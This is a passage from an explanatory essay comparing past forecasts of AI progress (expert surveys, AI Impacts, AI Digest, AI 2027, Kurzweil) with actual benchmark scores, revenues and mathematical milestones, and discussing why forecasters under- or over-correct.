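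The institute's expert panel made a similar mistake about programming. In late 2025, it forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

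A reader commented on that post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Five out of 15 is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Luck became a less likely explanation when the top score reached 53% by the end of 2025 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026.

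AI Impacts' 2016 survey once looked very accurate. It covered 32 milestones, including writing a high-school history essay, which the median forecast correctly placed in 2023. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the survey with events up to 2023 and found that experts had expected six milestones too early and six too late. The only result outside their 90% range was that AI still hadn't beaten the best human players at Angry Birds.

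AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022. When Alexander checked the forecasts, nine milestones had come sooner than the experts' median date and none later. None could have come later, because the earliest median date, 2024, had not yet passed. But the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. They expected AI to play poker at World Series level in 2027, though it had done so in 2019. ChatGPT met five other milestones about three months after the survey, though the experts had expected them to take between four and ten years.

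In the six years between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. Alexander suspects that respondents partly choose a number of years ahead that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year. If so, the 2016 group's accuracy was partly luck. The group was also badly wrong about mathematics, with a median date of 2066 for AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

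In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of these problems, Navier-Stokes. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof is a library of about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations behind the Lean proof checker and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

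The 60% forecast was fairly good for the question asked, with a penalty of 0.16, but the timing was a surprise. If the chance was the same every year, 60% by the end of 2040 implies only about 7% by September 2026, and someone who expected AI to keep improving would have given the first year an even lower probability. Todd, who sits on the panel, had given 7% by the end of 2027. He also reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054.

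In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but one success is weak evidence of skill, because so many people make predictions about AI that somebody will be right about almost any outcome.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

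At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed their median forecasts for the end of the year together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
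| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were more accurate than the experts' on benchmarks, but they covered only a year. The respondents still underestimated the companies' revenue by half and greatly overestimated public concern.

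*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that overall progress has moved at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. METR's time horizon was moving at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether it is compared with the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error, or the corrected version.

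Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August. Some of that rise may come from their dropping older predictions from the August grading, including the mid-2025 benchmarks on which the scenario had done badly. They also acknowledged some clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario predicted.

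In August, the speedup of AI research was well behind the scenario. In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead. Much of that change arose because the speedup is hard to measure, so the scenario's grade is less certain than a single percentage suggests.

The forecasters' expected dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in each of three updates in 2026. In August, Lifland was glad that he had once chosen 2030 for a superhuman coder when his model gave December 2028, though neither date had arrived. By November, he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone, in 2027.

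Kurzweil's record depends heavily on who grades it. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009, most of them from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and rated 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade the book's predictions for 2009, and they found about half of them right. When he did the same for the 2019 predictions, volunteers judged more than half to be plainly false. Graders can disagree because many of Kurzweil's predictions were about what people would commonly use, and a technology may exist without being common.

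His forecast for computing power is easier to check. He expected $1,000 to buy 20,000 trillion calculations a second by about 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card from late 2022, performs about 83 trillion standard operations a second. Per dollar, that is roughly 400 times less than he predicted, or 50 times less with the low-precision arithmetic common in AI.

### Do errors about benchmarks carry over?

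Forecasters who underestimate benchmark scores don't necessarily underestimate AI's economic effects. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Superforecasters did underestimate AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, participants underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

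One explanation is that benchmarks test tidy tasks with clear answers, while economic effects also depend on whether businesses change how they work. AI companies' revenue rises as soon as customers pay for AI, but GDP rises only if those customers produce more with it. Forecasters therefore can't simply use their past errors on benchmark scores to correct their predictions of when AI will transform the economy.

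Benchmark forecasts are also only weakly linked to AGI forecasts. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone who thinks the tests measure little of what AGI requires can expect scores to rise quickly and AGI to take decades. The 2022 tournament includes a more direct question, whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

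Forecasters who agree about AI progress may still disagree about the risk of catastrophe. In a 2025 pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The medians were 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. When participants assumed that AI could outperform people on month-long research projects, the medians were much closer, at 20.5% and 18%. But the experts' median was over 18% for each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. That gap did not close even when participants assumed a tenfold acceleration. The sample was tiny, so these results are only suggestive.

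The lack of a catastrophe so far hardly helps to choose between high and low forecasts of existential risk. If the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 is 25%, spread evenly over the years since 2022, the chance of getting through the first four years without one was still 98.5%. Someone who thinks there is no risk would have put it at 100%.

### Selection, interest and correction

AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond to the group's 2023 survey. These researchers expected human-level AI sooner, so their lower response rate probably made the survey's dates slightly too late. Selection is a bigger problem in the AI Digest survey, which recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media. Its results show how well a group of AI enthusiasts forecasts, and other people who expect fast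 progress may do worse.

People who work for AI companies expect faster progress than outsiders do. In October 2026, *The AI expectations gap*, by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Todd's review suggests that company leaders have been slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fifteen months later, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code at Anthropic, so his forecast was late but closer than most outsiders' would have been.

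Forecasters do learn from surprises. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) opened about a week after AI reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 olympiad. The median answer of 21 forecasters was December 2025, which almost completely corrected the tournament's mistake before the result came in.

If each surprise moves a forecast in the same direction, the corrections are too small. A forecaster who expects next month's news to move their predicted date for AGI closer should move it now. The expert panel's repeated underestimates of benchmark scores suggest that its members still give too little weight to the recent trend. Todd made this mistake in early 2025, when he placed his forecasts about halfway between the old rate of progress and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster rate continued.

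Forecasters can also overcorrect. The AI Digest survey first listed the best score on SWE-bench Verified as 55%, and its organisers updated the figure several weeks later, after OpenAI's o3 had reached 72%. Some respondents who started from the higher figure reasoned that scores climb quickly once they reach that range, and the median forecast of 88% proved too high. The forecasters who moved their dates to 2027 after METR's study may also have overcorrected, since they relied heavily on a single estimate from one company.
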